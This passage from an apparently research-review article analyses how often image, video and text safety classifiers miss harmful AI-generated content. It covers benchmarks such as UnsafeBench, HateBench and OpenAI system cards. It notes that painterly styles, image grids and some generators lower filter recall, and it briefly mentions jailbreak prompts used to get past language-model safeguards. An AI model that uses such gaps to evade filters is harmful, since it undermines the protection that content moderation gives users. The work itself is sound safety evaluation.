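| Sexual | 69.0%, 60.8% | 0.89, 0.87 | 0.866, 0.827 | Not covered |
| Violence | 39.4%, 44.8% | 0.82, 0.84 | 0.774, 0.712 | 0.693, 0.612 |

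GPT-4V's apparent improvement on shocking content is almost exactly the same as the invented classifier's, even though the invented classifier got no better. Across the benchmark, GPT-4V's F1 rose or fell with the share of unsafe images in ten of the 11 categories, and Q16's did so in eight of nine. Violence was the exception for both.

For hateful images, the calculation can use measured error rates, which Qu and colleagues report for the web and generated images combined. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of safe ones. If those rates are the same for both sets, the formula gives an F1 of 0.50 on the web images and 0.30 on the generated ones. The actual scores were 0.556 and 0.254, so the lower share of unsafe images among the generated ones accounts for about two-thirds of the fall. By the same calculation, it accounts for a little over half of the fall for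 Q16.

This weakens much of the benchmark's evidence in both directions, but it does not fully explain the drops in F1 on sexual content, where the unsafe share differs by only eight points. That difference lowers a classifier's F1 by less than 0.04, provided the classifier wrongly flagged no more than half of the safe web images. After allowing for it, the Stable Diffusion filter and NSFW_Detector each still lose almost 0.07, but it could account for more than half of NudeNet's smaller drop.

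Violence is a clearer case because F1 fell by 0.062 for GPT-4V and 0.081 for Q16, even though the generated half contains slightly more unsafe images, which should have raised it. But three other classifiers, including MultiHeaded, scored higher on the generated images, so those images were harder for only some classifiers.

GPT-4V may also do slightly worse on generated images, even though its overall score is stable. Across all categories, 36.2% of the web images and 43.6% of the generated ones are unsafe. That difference would raise the invented classifier's score by about 0.03, but GPT-4V's score did not rise.

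Qu and colleagues report F1 but not AUC, so their results do not show whether the Stable Diffusion filter needs only a lower threshold for generated images or is worse at telling harmful ones from harmless ones than it is with photographs.

### Painting style and grids

To find the cause of the losses, Qu and colleagues grouped similar misjudged images together and looked at a typical image from each group. They did this for the three sexual-content classifiers whose scores had fallen, and for Q16 and GPT-4V on violence. Many of the generated images that the classifiers had wrongly passed as safe showed nudity or fighting in an artistic style, and others were grids of smaller pictures, usually four or nine.

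They then tested these features in a small experiment, starting with 40 realistic images from LAION-5B, 20 sexual and 20 violent, that the relevant classifiers had judged correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to turn each image into six versions "in the style of oil painting", at strengths from 0.1 to 0.6. They also made three grid versions of each, with four, nine and 16 parts. They checked the painted versions by eye and removed cases where the content had changed, which left 17 originals and 153 variations.

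NSFW_Detector, NudeNet and Q16 generally became less accurate as the painting style grew stronger and the grids grew finer. For one violent image, Q16 flagged the original but classified some of the variations as safe. Because the subject stayed the same, this supports the idea that style and layout can cause errors in a classifier trained only on real-world images.

The size of the effect is much less certain. With 17 originals divided among three classifiers and two kinds of content, one image can noticeably change a percentage. Qu and colleagues also started only with images that the classifiers had judged correctly, so accuracy could only fall. The classifiers would probably have misclassified some borderline images after any alteration.

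The experiment also does not show that generation itself causes the errors. A grid of ordinary press photographs might mislead Q16 in the same way. For the painted versions, Stable Diffusion changed the style but also passed every image through its autoencoder, which leaves traces. All six strengths involve the autoencoder, so the further losses at higher strengths probably come from the style. Having Stable Diffusion redraw the same images as photographs would have been a useful control. If accuracy had held up on those, style would be the likely cause.

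Unlike the traces that detectors use, an oil-painting style is not specific to one generator. A filter that fails on violence in a painted style may therefore work well on photorealistic images from a new generator.

### Errors on human-made art

Classifiers also have trouble with nudes that people painted or photographed. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three classifiers: a version of NudeNet, Yahoo's OpenNSFW2 and the dating app Bumble's Private Detector. The test images were 143 contemporary artworks that online platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from the WikiArt collection and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit.

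| Share flagged as unsafe | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored contemporary art | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Riccio and colleagues define all artistic nudity as safe, so every flagged artwork is a false alarm. In UnsafeBench, the typical problem with artistic nudity is that classifiers miss it. The findings differ because Qu and colleagues label images by applying OpenAI's policy to their content regardless of style, so a painted nude can be as unsafe as a photographed one.

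NudeNet flagged 8% of the WikiArt paintings, which Riccio and colleagues count as an error rate of 8%. Under a policy that prohibits nudity in any style, the same output would contain far more errors, because most of the other 92% would be misses. Before a developer can say that a filter fails on generated art, it has to decide whether the filter should block that art.

The classifiers flagged contemporary works much more often than WikiArt nudes. This may be another effect of style, since about two-thirds of the contemporary works are photographs or photorealistic drawings. But platforms had already censored all the contemporary works, so they may also be more explicit than the average painting.

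Within WikiArt, false alarms varied by artist and period. All three classifiers flagged 11 of the 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova but 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. OpenNSFW2 flagged about half of the female nudes from before 1800 and about a fifth of those from after 2000. These differences cannot come from a generator, so a gap between web images and Lexica images could partly reflect the styles in each collection.

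Riccio and colleagues then trained the classifiers further on WikiArt nudes and pornography. Afterwards, all three were more than 95% accurate on new images from those two sources, but they correctly passed only about 60% of the contemporary artworks. Private Detector's pass rate on these artworks fell from 78.5% to 57.9%. A harmful-content classifier can therefore do well on the sources it was trained on but badly on another, even when people made all the images.

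### Other differences between the two halves

The UnsafeBench researchers discarded 13% of the images from LAION-5B as unusable, but 29% of the generated images from Lexica. Removing unclear images probably made the remaining generated images easier to classify than those a filter would face in use, so the benchmark may understate how difficult generated images are.

Disagreement between annotators is a less likely explanation for the gap. Their overall kappa of 0.47 is only moderate, which limits how high any classifier can score. But agreement was similar for web images (0.49) and generated ones (0.46), so disagreement should have lowered both sets of scores by similar amounts. It could still affect individual categories, particularly those with few unsafe images. The generated half has only 44 hateful images, for example, so a few doubtful labels could noticeably shift that category's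 F1.

Searching both collections with the same terms does not guarantee the same subjects either. A search for "knife attacks" might return news photographs from LAION-5B and fantasy battles from Lexica. The people in the pictures may differ too, which can affect the false-alarm rate. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) found that three classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. They also found that the classifiers made more mistakes on younger people and people with lighter skin. If one collection has more harmless pictures of young women than the other, its false-alarm rate could be higher for that reason alone.

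The age of the generated images is another limitation. Qu and colleagues presented UnsafeBench at the ACM CCS security conference in October 2025, but most of its generated images come from early text-to-image models, chiefly Stable Diffusion. The researchers measured more noise in the generated images than in the web images, and many of the generated images had the artistic styles and grid layouts that misled the classifiers. Newer generators can produce images that look much more like photographs, which may be easier for a filter trained on photographs to classify.

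An experiment in *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this but does not prove it. Friedrich and colleagues trained an image generator, then fine-tuned it on a small set of real images that four safety classifiers had all judged safe. On mostly adversarial prompts, the share of outputs that one classifier flagged rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They think fine-tuning may have made the generator more capable and its images more realistic. The generator may have become better at depicting what the prompts asked for, or the classifier may have recognised the content more easily. Without human labels, the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

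Qu and colleagues recommend adding generated images to a filter's training data, and they trained their own classifier, PerspectiveVision, on part of UnsafeBench. The benchmark supports this advice for the kinds of generated images it contains, but it does not show whether training on them would also help a filter classify images from current generators.

### Later comparisons

A better comparison would use real and generated versions of the same scenes. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024), a study of classifiers for harmful video, comes closer to this than UnsafeBench. It uses one set of real videos, in six categories including sexual content, violence and abuse, and another made with video generators. Some of the prompts for the generators were captions and screenshots from the real videos, and others came from existing collections of unsafe text and images.

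The table shows accuracy and average precision, both in percent. Accuracy is averaged over the six categories and requires the model to identify the right kind of violation. Average precision, which Chen and colleagues report for only some models, measures how well a model ranks unsafe videos above safe ones.

| Model | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, generated | Average precision, real | Average precision, generated |
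|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 44.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.5 | 42.8 | – | – |
| InternVL2-26B | 37.8 | 41.4 | 88.1 | 86.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 29.1 | 34.2 | 80.1 | 74.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 24.6 | 26.7 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
| LlavaGuard-34B | 20.1 | 22.9 | 90.1 | 87.7 |
| Holmes-VAD | 18.1 | 18.9 | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| SafeWatch | 72.6 | 72.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 |

Seven of the eight models were slightly more accurate on generated videos, and SafeWatch was nearly level. Average precision was lower on generated videos for all six models with available scores, but by less than three points for five of them. Like F1, average precision depends on the share of unsafe items, so small differences may reflect that share rather than the models. Neither accuracy nor average precision shows the sharp drop common among synthetic-image detectors.

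Chen and colleagues write that SafeWatch's average performance is 18% lower on generated videos, but their tables show a fall of that size only for abuse, where accuracy went from 71.3% to 53.3%. SafeWatch did better on the generated videos in four of the other five categories. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to video generators that could not depict complex abuse clearly. If so, the videos may have lacked some of the evidence a classifier needs.

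SafeWatch was trained on both real and generated videos, so its steady accuracy does not show how a classifier trained only on real ones would perform. The selection of videos may also have made the generated set easier to classify. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to discard generated videos that did not show the main points of their prompts, which removed 57.3% of them, and added borderline harmless videos to the real set. Some generated videos started from a real one, but the study compares only averages over the two sets, not each generated video with its source.

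*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a newer test set of 650 real images and 2,213 generated ones, all checked and labelled by hand. The generators include Stable Diffusion 2.1, Flux.1-dev and Janus Pro, a multimodal language model. GPT-4o was 75.8% accurate on the set and the paper's own classifier was 91.3% accurate, but these figures combine real and generated images. Separate scores would show whether the gap in UnsafeBench persists with newer generators, although the real and generated images would still not be matched by subject.

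Tests that use only generated images, such as those by Giakoumoglou and colleagues and Leng and colleagues, can show how much a filter misses but not whether it would miss less on photographs. Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that training mainly on real-world images probably contributes to the misses they found, but they did not test this. The closest thing to a matched comparison is the UnsafeBench experiment with oil paintings and grids, which has only 17 original images and no photorealistic copies.

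## How much generated harmful content do current moderation systems miss, and does the generator matter?

In published tests, moderation systems miss anywhere from under 1% to over 90% of harmful generated images and videos, depending on the kind of harm, the threshold, and whether the classifier has a category for that harm. The share missed also differs between generators, but this seems to depend more on what each generator depicts than on the traces it leaves in the pixels.

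### Three systems and 1,500 labelled images

Giakoumoglou and colleagues provide the most detailed figures based on human labels. Their test set has 1,500 images, 300 from each of five open generators. Three are standard models: Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. Members of online communities made the other two, AbsoluteReality and Juggernaut-XL, by further training Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and advertise them as able to make explicit images. A sixth of the prompts were ordinary news captions, and the rest asked for sexual content, gore, self-harm, harmful stereotypes or hate. The researchers switched off the generators' external filters.

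Eight people rated the images for each kind of harm as safe, mild, moderate or extreme, with at least four raters per image. They agreed closely on sexual content and violence, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.85, and less closely on hate and stereotypes, at just over 0.6. The main results count mild images as harmful. The table shows how three ready-made systems did at a threshold of 0.5.

| Content | Moderation API (OpenAI), recall | AUC | Rekognition (Amazon), recall | AUC | ShieldGemma 2 (Google), recall | AUC |
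|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 30.4% | 0.92 | 70.7% | 0.83 | 20.1% | 0.50 |
| Violence | 68.6% | 0.94 | 63.4% | 0.81 | 37.2% | 0.79 |
| Self-harm | 14.9% | 0.95 | 64.9% | 0.71 | 58.5% | 0.68 |
| Hate | 4.3% | 0.49 | 6.8% | 0.53 | 56.0% | 0.64 |
| Stereotypes | 8.2% | 0.47 | 0% | 0.49 | 31.7% | 0.46 |

Low recall has different causes in different rows, and some are much easier to fix than others.

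### Misses that a lower threshold could fix

The Moderation API missed about seven in ten sexual images. Its recall of 30.4% and precision of 98.2% imply that it caught about 56 of 184 sexual images and wrongly flagged only one of the other 1,300 or so. Its AUC of 0.92 means that it usually scored sexual images above the others, so a developer who wanted to catch more could lower the threshold a long way before false alarms became common.

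The API's average precision of 0.77 gives a rough idea of how accurate its flags would be if the threshold were lowered to catch more images. Precision cannot exceed 1, so the levels of recall up to the current 0.304 contribute at most 0.304 to that average. The remaining 0.466 must come from the higher levels, which cover 0.696 of the range, so precision there averages at least 0.466 / 0.696, or 0.67. About two-thirds of the flags would still be right on average as the threshold fell. That is similar to Rekognition, which caught 70.7% of the sexual images with a precision of 64.7%. Precision would be lower on a service where sexual images are rarer than the 12% in this test.

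The same problem is more extreme for self-harm images. The API caught only about 14 of 94, again with a single false alarm, even though its AUC was 0.95.

Some of the misses also depend on what the annotators counted as harmful. A mild sexual image might show a suggestive pose without nudity, which many policies allow. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted mild images as safe, the API's recall on sexual content rose to 44.4%. The two sets of percentages imply that it had caught about one of 60 mild images and 55 of 124 moderate or extreme ones. Nearly half of its misses were therefore mild images, but it also missed more than half of the moderate or extreme ones.

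Rekognition's AUC is less useful for predicting what a lower threshold would do. Rekognition apparently returned few scores below the threshold, so the test could not measure how well it ranks the images it passed. Its figures imply that it correctly passed 94.6% of the non-sexual images. The mean of that and its 70.7% recall is 0.83, the same as its AUC. The two are equal when a classifier gives only two distinct scores, and they also match for violence and hate.

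### Misses that no threshold could fix

On stereotypes, all three systems had an AUC just below 0.5, so lowering the threshold would flag harmless images at least as fast as harmful ones.

The likely reason is that the Moderation API and ShieldGemma 2 have no category for stereotypes or hate. Giakoumoglou and colleagues therefore used each system's highest score in any category. A demeaning caricature without blood or nudity matches none of these categories, and detecting it would take a classifier that has a category for it. The paper says the API flagged virtually no images, but the API's precision of 5.2% and recall of 8.2% imply about 288 flags, of which about 15 were right. Presumably it flagged most of the others for violence or nudity. These systems would probably miss a photograph of a demeaning caricature too, so the result is weak evidence that generated images are especially hard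 to moderate.

Hate may be partly different, because some hateful images depend on written words. Generators can misspell or distort lettering, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that this may hide some of the meaning from a moderation system. They give examples but do not measure how often this happens. Text in a photograph of a real banner is usually legible, so this would be an effect of generation.

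ShieldGemma 2's result on sexual content is harder to explain, because the model was built to detect it. Its AUC was 0.50, and its precision of 10.0% was lower than random flagging would have achieved. Such a classifier should do better than this on images from almost any source, so the way the researchers ran it may be partly responsible. Google trained it on thousands of generated images, so a lack of them is not an obvious explanation.

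The test included no photographs, so we can't tell how much generation adds to the misses. The Moderation API caught 30.4% of the generated sexual images. If it also caught about 30% of photographs with the same content, its high threshold would explain the misses, and generation would have had no effect on recall. If it caught 80% of the photographs, generation would account for a loss of about 50 points.

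### High agreement with many misses

Leng and colleagues also tested the Moderation API on generated images, and their result looks much better. Two people labelled 400 randomly chosen images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. The API agreed with the final labels on 89.2% of the images. The researchers therefore used it to measure how often seven generators produced unsafe images.

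Agreement counts every safe image that a classifier passes, so it can be high even when recall is low. In the test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, the API made about 129 errors on sexual content in 1,500 images, and 128 of them were misses. Its agreement with the human labels was 91.4%, slightly higher than the 89.2%, but its recall was only 30.4%.

Leng and colleagues report an agreement rate of 89.2% on 400 images, which means about 43 errors. They do not report recall or the number of unsafe images, so their check does not show how much the API missed. If 200 of the images were unsafe, the API caught at least 157 of them, or 78.5%. If only 60 were unsafe, it could have caught as few as 17, or 28%.

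The two sets of images also differ in ways that could affect the API's real accuracy. Leng and colleagues combined all kinds of harm into one label, so an image could count as correctly flagged even if the API flagged it for the wrong reason. Their images may also include many that are easy to judge safe. On 50 complicated unsafe prompts, 80% of the images Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced were damaged, showing, for example, meaningless pixels or the prompt's own words. The API classified 99.4% of these damaged images as safe.

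The same check covered two other classifiers. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter matched human labels on only 59.0% of the images, but it checks only for sexual content, and the labels covered five kinds of harm. Unsafe Diffusion, the classifier that *UnsafeBench* calls MultiHeaded, matched on 73.5%. It was trained only on generated images, all from older generators. This training was evidently not enough to make it better than a general moderation service on images from newer generators, though different definitions of "unsafe" may also have lowered its score.

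Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had three experts label 8,015 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 for nudity, violence and horror. They compared these labels with the output of four classifiers and found that disagreements arose partly because the classifiers differed in how readily they labelled images unsafe. Abstract or artistic content and poor image quality also contributed. Of these causes, only poor image quality is specific to generated images, and it should matter less as generators improve.

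The choice of images to label can also distort recall. For *DIFFUSIONDB*, Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) collected 14 million Stable Diffusion images from the developer's public chat server. They found sexual or violent images that both the built-in filter and the server's moderators had missed, so they ran another classifier for sexual content. They then checked 5,000 of its decisions by hand, half on images it had flagged and half on images it had passed. Recall in this sample was 97.2%. But flagged images were rare in the full collection, so each miss in the sample stood for many more. Correcting for this lowered recall to 30.4%, by coincidence the same as the Moderation API's on sexual content. The two figures imply that the researchers multiplied each miss by about 80. The classifier's precision was also poor, at 31.5%.

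### Comparing generators on sexual content

For each generator and kind of prompt, Giakoumoglou and colleagues report the share of 50 images that people judged harmful. They separately report the share that the Moderation API flagged in a much larger set that people did not label. Nearly all of the API's flags for sexual content are correct, so dividing the second share by the first gives a rough estimate of its recall for each generator.

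The table does this for prompts that asked for sexual content. The last column uses 95% confidence intervals to show how much the estimate could change because the human-labelled samples are small.

| Generator | Judged sexual by people | Flagged by the API | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbsoluteReality | 54% | 45.8% | 0.85 | 0.68 to 1.13 |
| Juggernaut-XL | 50% | 32.6% | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.89 |
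| SDXL | 32% | 10.6% | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.51 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 36% | 10.4% | 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.43 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 66% | 10.4% | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.20 |

People found FLUX's images sexual more often than any other generator's, but the API flagged only about a tenth of the FLUX images that people found sexual. Small samples make the ranking of generators with similar recall uncertain, but they cannot explain the gap in recall between AbsoluteReality and FLUX. That gap is also larger than most of the gaps *UnsafeBench* reports between photographs and generated images, although those are differences in F1 rather than recall.

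FLUX's images may simply have been less explicit. The API caught far more moderate and extreme images than mild ones, but Giakoumoglou and colleagues do not report severity separately for each generator. Mild images alone are unlikely to explain FLUX's result. At the API's overall detection rates for mild and more explicit images, about 22 of FLUX's 33 sexual images would have to be mild, and all five generators together made only 23 mild images from these prompts. But the moderate label covers both partial nudity and overtly sexual scenes. If FLUX mostly produced partial nudity and AbsoluteReality mostly produced overtly sexual scenes, the API could treat their images very differently even when the labels are identical.

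A comparison of Juggernaut-XL and SDXL supports this explanation. Juggernaut-XL is SDXL with further training, so the two share an architecture, but the ratio is about twice as high for Juggernaut-XL. A difference in content is a simpler explanation than a change in the traces in the generator's images, because community developers trained Juggernaut-XL to be able to produce explicit pictures. Further training can change those traces, though, as Cao and colleagues found when they tested detectors on a modified version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

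Unfamiliar artistic style is not the main explanation for this pattern. In *UnsafeBench*, paintings and other unrealistic images misled some classifiers. Here the annotators rated FLUX's harmful images as the most realistic, with 30.9% looking clearly like photographs, while about three-quarters of AbsoluteReality's looked unrealistic. If unrealistic images were the main problem, the API should have done better on FLUX than on AbsoluteReality, but it did not.

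FLUX's images are not hard to moderate in general, either. For self-harm prompts, the API's ratio was 0.21 on FLUX and no more than 0.10 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, Juggernaut-XL and SDXL. AbsoluteReality made too few self-harm images for a useful comparison. For hate prompts, Rekognition's ratio was 0.30 on FLUX and between 0.05 and 0.15 on the others. A trace that made FLUX's images hard to classify should have lowered these ratios too, unless it affected only sexual images. The ratios may be higher on FLUX because it depicted self-harm and hate symbols more clearly, as its high rate of human-confirmed self-harm images suggests.

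### Comparing generators on violence

One row of the Moderation API's violence figures appears to be wrong. The paper's figures don't match Giakoumoglou and colleagues' statement that the API and Rekognition rank the generators in the same order on gore prompts, with Juggernaut-XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 highest and AbsoluteReality lowest.

| Generator | Judged violent by people | Flagged by the API | Ratio | Flagged by Rekognition | Ratio |
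|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbsoluteReality | 84% | 19.6% | 0.23 | 60.9% | 0.73 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 94% | 53.8% | 0.57 | 68.9% | 0.73 |
| Juggernaut-XL | 96% | 76.8% | 0.80 | 75.5% | 0.79 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 98% | 33.2% | 0.34 | 76.6% | 0.78 |
| SDXL | 74% | 57.6% | 0.78 | 56.3% | 0.76 |

According to the table, the API flagged AbsoluteReality's images least often and Stable Diffusion 3.5's second least, but Rekognition flagged SDXL's least often.

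The 1,500 human-labelled images can be used to check which figures are reliable. The API's precision and recall on violence imply that it flagged about 379 of them. The rates given for the larger set, averaged over the generators for each kind of prompt, imply only about 314. For Rekognition, the two methods give about 349 and 351. The API's two totals would match if it had flagged about 74% of the gore images on average, rather than the 48% in the table. Sampling is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the most likely explanation is an error in the API's gore row.

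Rekognition's row passes the check and shows almost no generator effect. Its ratio is between 0.73 and 0.79 for all five generators, even though they include three generations of Stable Diffusion and one model from another developer. The API's figures for violent images made from self-harm prompts do not have the same problem. They give ratios from 0.63 to 0.90, a much narrower spread than for sexual content.

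Recall on violent images may vary less between generators because they all produced graphic scenes. People judged 89.2% of the images from gore prompts violent and 46.8% extreme, while they judged 6.0% of the images from sexual prompts extreme in sexual content. With fewer borderline images, differences in severity can affect recall less.

### Generators that make different kinds of harmful image

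A filter's effect can depend on the generator even if the filter recognises each kind of image equally well. Leng and colleagues added an NSFW detector as an output filter and used the Moderation API to check the images it let through. On long, detailed prompts, the average share of unsafe images fell from 0.613 to 0.443 for Janus Pro and from 0.280 to 0.190 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but stayed at 0.300 for TokenFlow.

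The filter had no measurable effect for TokenFlow, which the researchers note cannot produce explicit sexual images. A filter that mainly detects nudity would have had almost nothing to catch, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that TokenFlow's images are harder to recognise. These figures also understate how many unsafe images got through, because they leave out any that both the filter and the API missed.

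### Detectors and explicit images

The content of an image affects synthetic-image detectors too. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested four detectors on their labelled images. All four were first trained on Stable Diffusion images made from harmless everyday captions, and three were tested again after further training on images from social media, including explicit ones. The table gives the average score, in percent, for images that the annotators rated safe and for those they rated extreme. Every image is generated, so a higher score is better.

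| Detector | Original, safe | Original, extreme | Further trained, safe | Further trained, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 87.6 | 79.9 | 81.4 | 97.3 |
| RINE | 57.5 | 48.9 | 74.7 | 88.9 |
| NPR | 34.4 | 24.4 | 60.0 | 73.1 |
| DE-FAKE | 77.9 | 67.0 | – | – |

All four original detectors gave lower scores to extreme images, but the pattern reversed after further training. Unfamiliar subject matter, which also hurt the performance of the detector CoDA, is therefore a problem for platforms trying to find fake sexual images of real people.

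Some generators produced more extreme images than others, so part of the decline could reflect the mix of generators. The test also included no real explicit photographs, so it cannot show whether the further-trained detectors recognise generated images better or have only learned to treat explicit content as a sign of generation. If they have only learned the latter, they would wrongly flag real explicit photographs.

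### What OpenAI reports about its own filters

Developers can test their filters on their own generators' outputs, and OpenAI has published several such results. These results look much better than those from independent tests, but they measure different things.

OpenAI (2025) tested GPT-4o's image generator by rerunning thousands of adversarial conversations from its external testers. With prompt and output blocking, 95.5% of attempts produced no prohibited image, and the system accepted 94.1% of legitimate requests. When the chat model could also refuse, 97.1% of attempts produced no prohibited image, but the system accepted only 85.6% of legitimate requests. The 95.5% includes attempts that the prompt check stopped, and presumably also those where the generator made something harmless, so it doesn't measure the output filter's recall.

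OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports recall for video. OpenAI generated videos with a version of the model that does not refuse requests, then ran its safety system on the frames, captions and audio transcripts. The share of unsafe videos blocked ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. Self-harm also had the most false alarms, at 5.4% of harmless videos. The Moderation API had the opposite trade-off at a threshold of 0.5, missing 85% of self-harm images but raising almost no false alarms. The two tests use different systems and media, but they illustrate how much a developer can trade one error for the other.

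The most useful figures are in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which reports the output filter's recall separately. OpenAI tested two modes of the product with prompts designed to produce prohibited images. In standard mode, the generator makes an image directly, while in thinking mode a reasoning model first works on the request and often turns it into a safe one.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
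|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated policy | 685 | 464 |
| Output filter's recall | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Prompt check's recall | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Combined recall | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed violations, share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The output filter missed about one in eight violating images in standard mode and almost one in four in thinking mode. But thinking mode also produced fewer violating images, which offset the weaker filtering, so the last row alone makes the two modes look equally well filtered.

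The drop in recall is again better explained by a change in what the images show than by a change in the traces the generator leaves in them. The prompt check does not examine the finished image, but its recall fell even more than the output filter's. Thinking mode probably removed the most obvious violations, leaving images that came from more innocent-looking requests and may well be harder for an output filter to judge. A developer who makes a generator safer can therefore see its filter's measured recall fall even though the filter is no worse.

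A model judged each image ten times, and the consensus determined whether the image violated policy. If that model and the output filter miss the same kinds of images, those images aren't counted as violations, and measured recall is higher than true recall. Human labels on a sample of the images that both passed would show how serious this problem is.

The later card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 compares generators under OpenAI's safeguards but gives no separate recall for the output filter. On adversarial prompts, OpenAI found that the system would have shown unsafe images 1.09% of the time with one new model and 1.41% with the other, against 1.64% with Images 2.0. The Images 2.0 figure is almost twice the 0.9% in the earlier card for the same product, so results from different cards are not comparable. The rates also varied by policy, and with the better new model they ranged from 0.52% on sexual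 prompts to 2.86% on prompts about wrongdoing. None of the differences from Images 2.0 in these rates was statistically significant, so the new generators did not measurably weaken the system as a whole.

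## Do text safety classifiers fail when the language model changes?

Some text classifiers do much worse on one language model's output than on another's, but output from newer models is not consistently harder to classify. A lower score also does not always mean that the classifier misses more harmful content. Text is useful here because researchers have run the same harmful-content classifiers on labelled outputs from several named generators, which is rare for images.

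### Hate speech from six language models

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight hate-speech classifiers on text from six language models. They asked each model to write about 34 groups, such as Muslims, women and refugees, using three negative prompts and three positive or neutral ones. They sent each prompt both on its own and inside two jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's safeguards. Two of the researchers labelled each text, and a third voted when they disagreed. Excluding refusals, the dataset contained 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 harmless ones.

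The table gives macro F1, the average of a classifier's F1 on hateful texts and its F1 on harmless ones, for four of the classifiers. Perspective is a Google service, Moderation is from OpenAI, LFTW is from Meta, and TweetHate is an open classifier trained on tweets. Agreement between annotators is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The last row is for comments people posted on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

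| Writer | Hateful share | Agreement | Perspective | Moderation | LFTW | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 0.95 | 0.878 | 0.905 | 0.844 | 0.840 |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 0.96 | 0.621 | 0.658 | 0.710 | 0.824 |
| Vicuna | 62% | 0.93 | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.892 | 0.949 |
| Baichuan2 | 45% | 0.91 | 0.855 | 0.899 | 0.895 | 0.917 |
| Dolly 2 | 36% | 0.71 | 0.809 | 0.852 | 0.784 | 0.787 |
| OPT | 27% | 0.61 | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.687 | 0.731 |
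| People | – | – | 0.679 | 0.632 | 0.660 | 0.742 |

All eight classifiers scored lower on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. Shen and colleagues conclude that classifiers lose effectiveness on newer models, but that conclusion depends on a single pair of versions. Scores were also low on OPT, which is older than GPT-3.5, though some of those errors may come from doubtful labels, because the annotators often disagreed about OPT's text. They agreed almost perfectly about GPT-4's text, so labelling can't explain the drop on GPT-4. TweetHate, which learned from human writing, lost only 0.016 between the two versions, so a newer model does not necessarily make such a classifier much less effective.

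Perspective's macro F1 fell by 0.257 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 because it wrongly flagged a larger share of harmless texts. It correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. These figures and its macro F1 scores imply that it caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and about 98% of GPT-4's. A smaller share of GPT-4's texts were hateful, but this explains very little of the drop. If Perspective's error rates on both models had matched its overall rates, its macro F1 would have been about 0.81 on GPT-3.5 and 0.79 on GPT-4.

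The likely cause is swearing. Shen and colleagues found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. Some of it was used to praise the group in question. GPT-4's text also had a more varied vocabulary and was less fluent by their measures.

### The 2026 replication

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) ran current versions of the classifiers on the original texts and found the same gap. OpenAI's newer moderation model had an F1 of 0.941 on GPT-3.5's texts and 0.658 on GPT-4's. This F1 is for the hateful class alone, though, so it depends on how common hateful texts are. At the moderation model's overall error rates, GPT-4's smaller share of hateful texts would alone have lowered F1 from about 0.89 to 0.77, about two-fifths of the drop.

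Becker and colleagues also generated new texts with the original six models and three others, GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and Mistral-Instruct. GPT-5-mini, which had matched the human labels on 86.4% of the original texts, labeled the new ones. Mistral-Instruct produced the most hateful texts, and GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and the current version of GPT-4 produced none, even with the jailbreaks. The researchers write that classifiers still do worse on newer models "such as GPT4 or GPT5", but the experiment cannot show how much hateful text from GPT-5-nano the classifiers would miss, because that model produced none.

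The threshold also changed some results. Becker and colleagues set each threshold to maximise F1 over the whole collection. With these thresholds, all but one of the classifiers wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people, a problem that did not appear with the original thresholds.

### Text by people and text by models

Six of the eight classifiers in *HateBench* scored lower on the human comments than on text from any of the language models. If classifiers trained on human writing generally failed on generated text, one would expect the opposite. The replication also found low scores on human comments.

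The comparison does not show that model-written hate is inherently easier to catch, because the content was not matched. The models answered simple requests for toxic or positive statements, while people on social media reply to one another, so a classifier given only one comment lacks the context. The human comments also came from a different dataset with its own labels.

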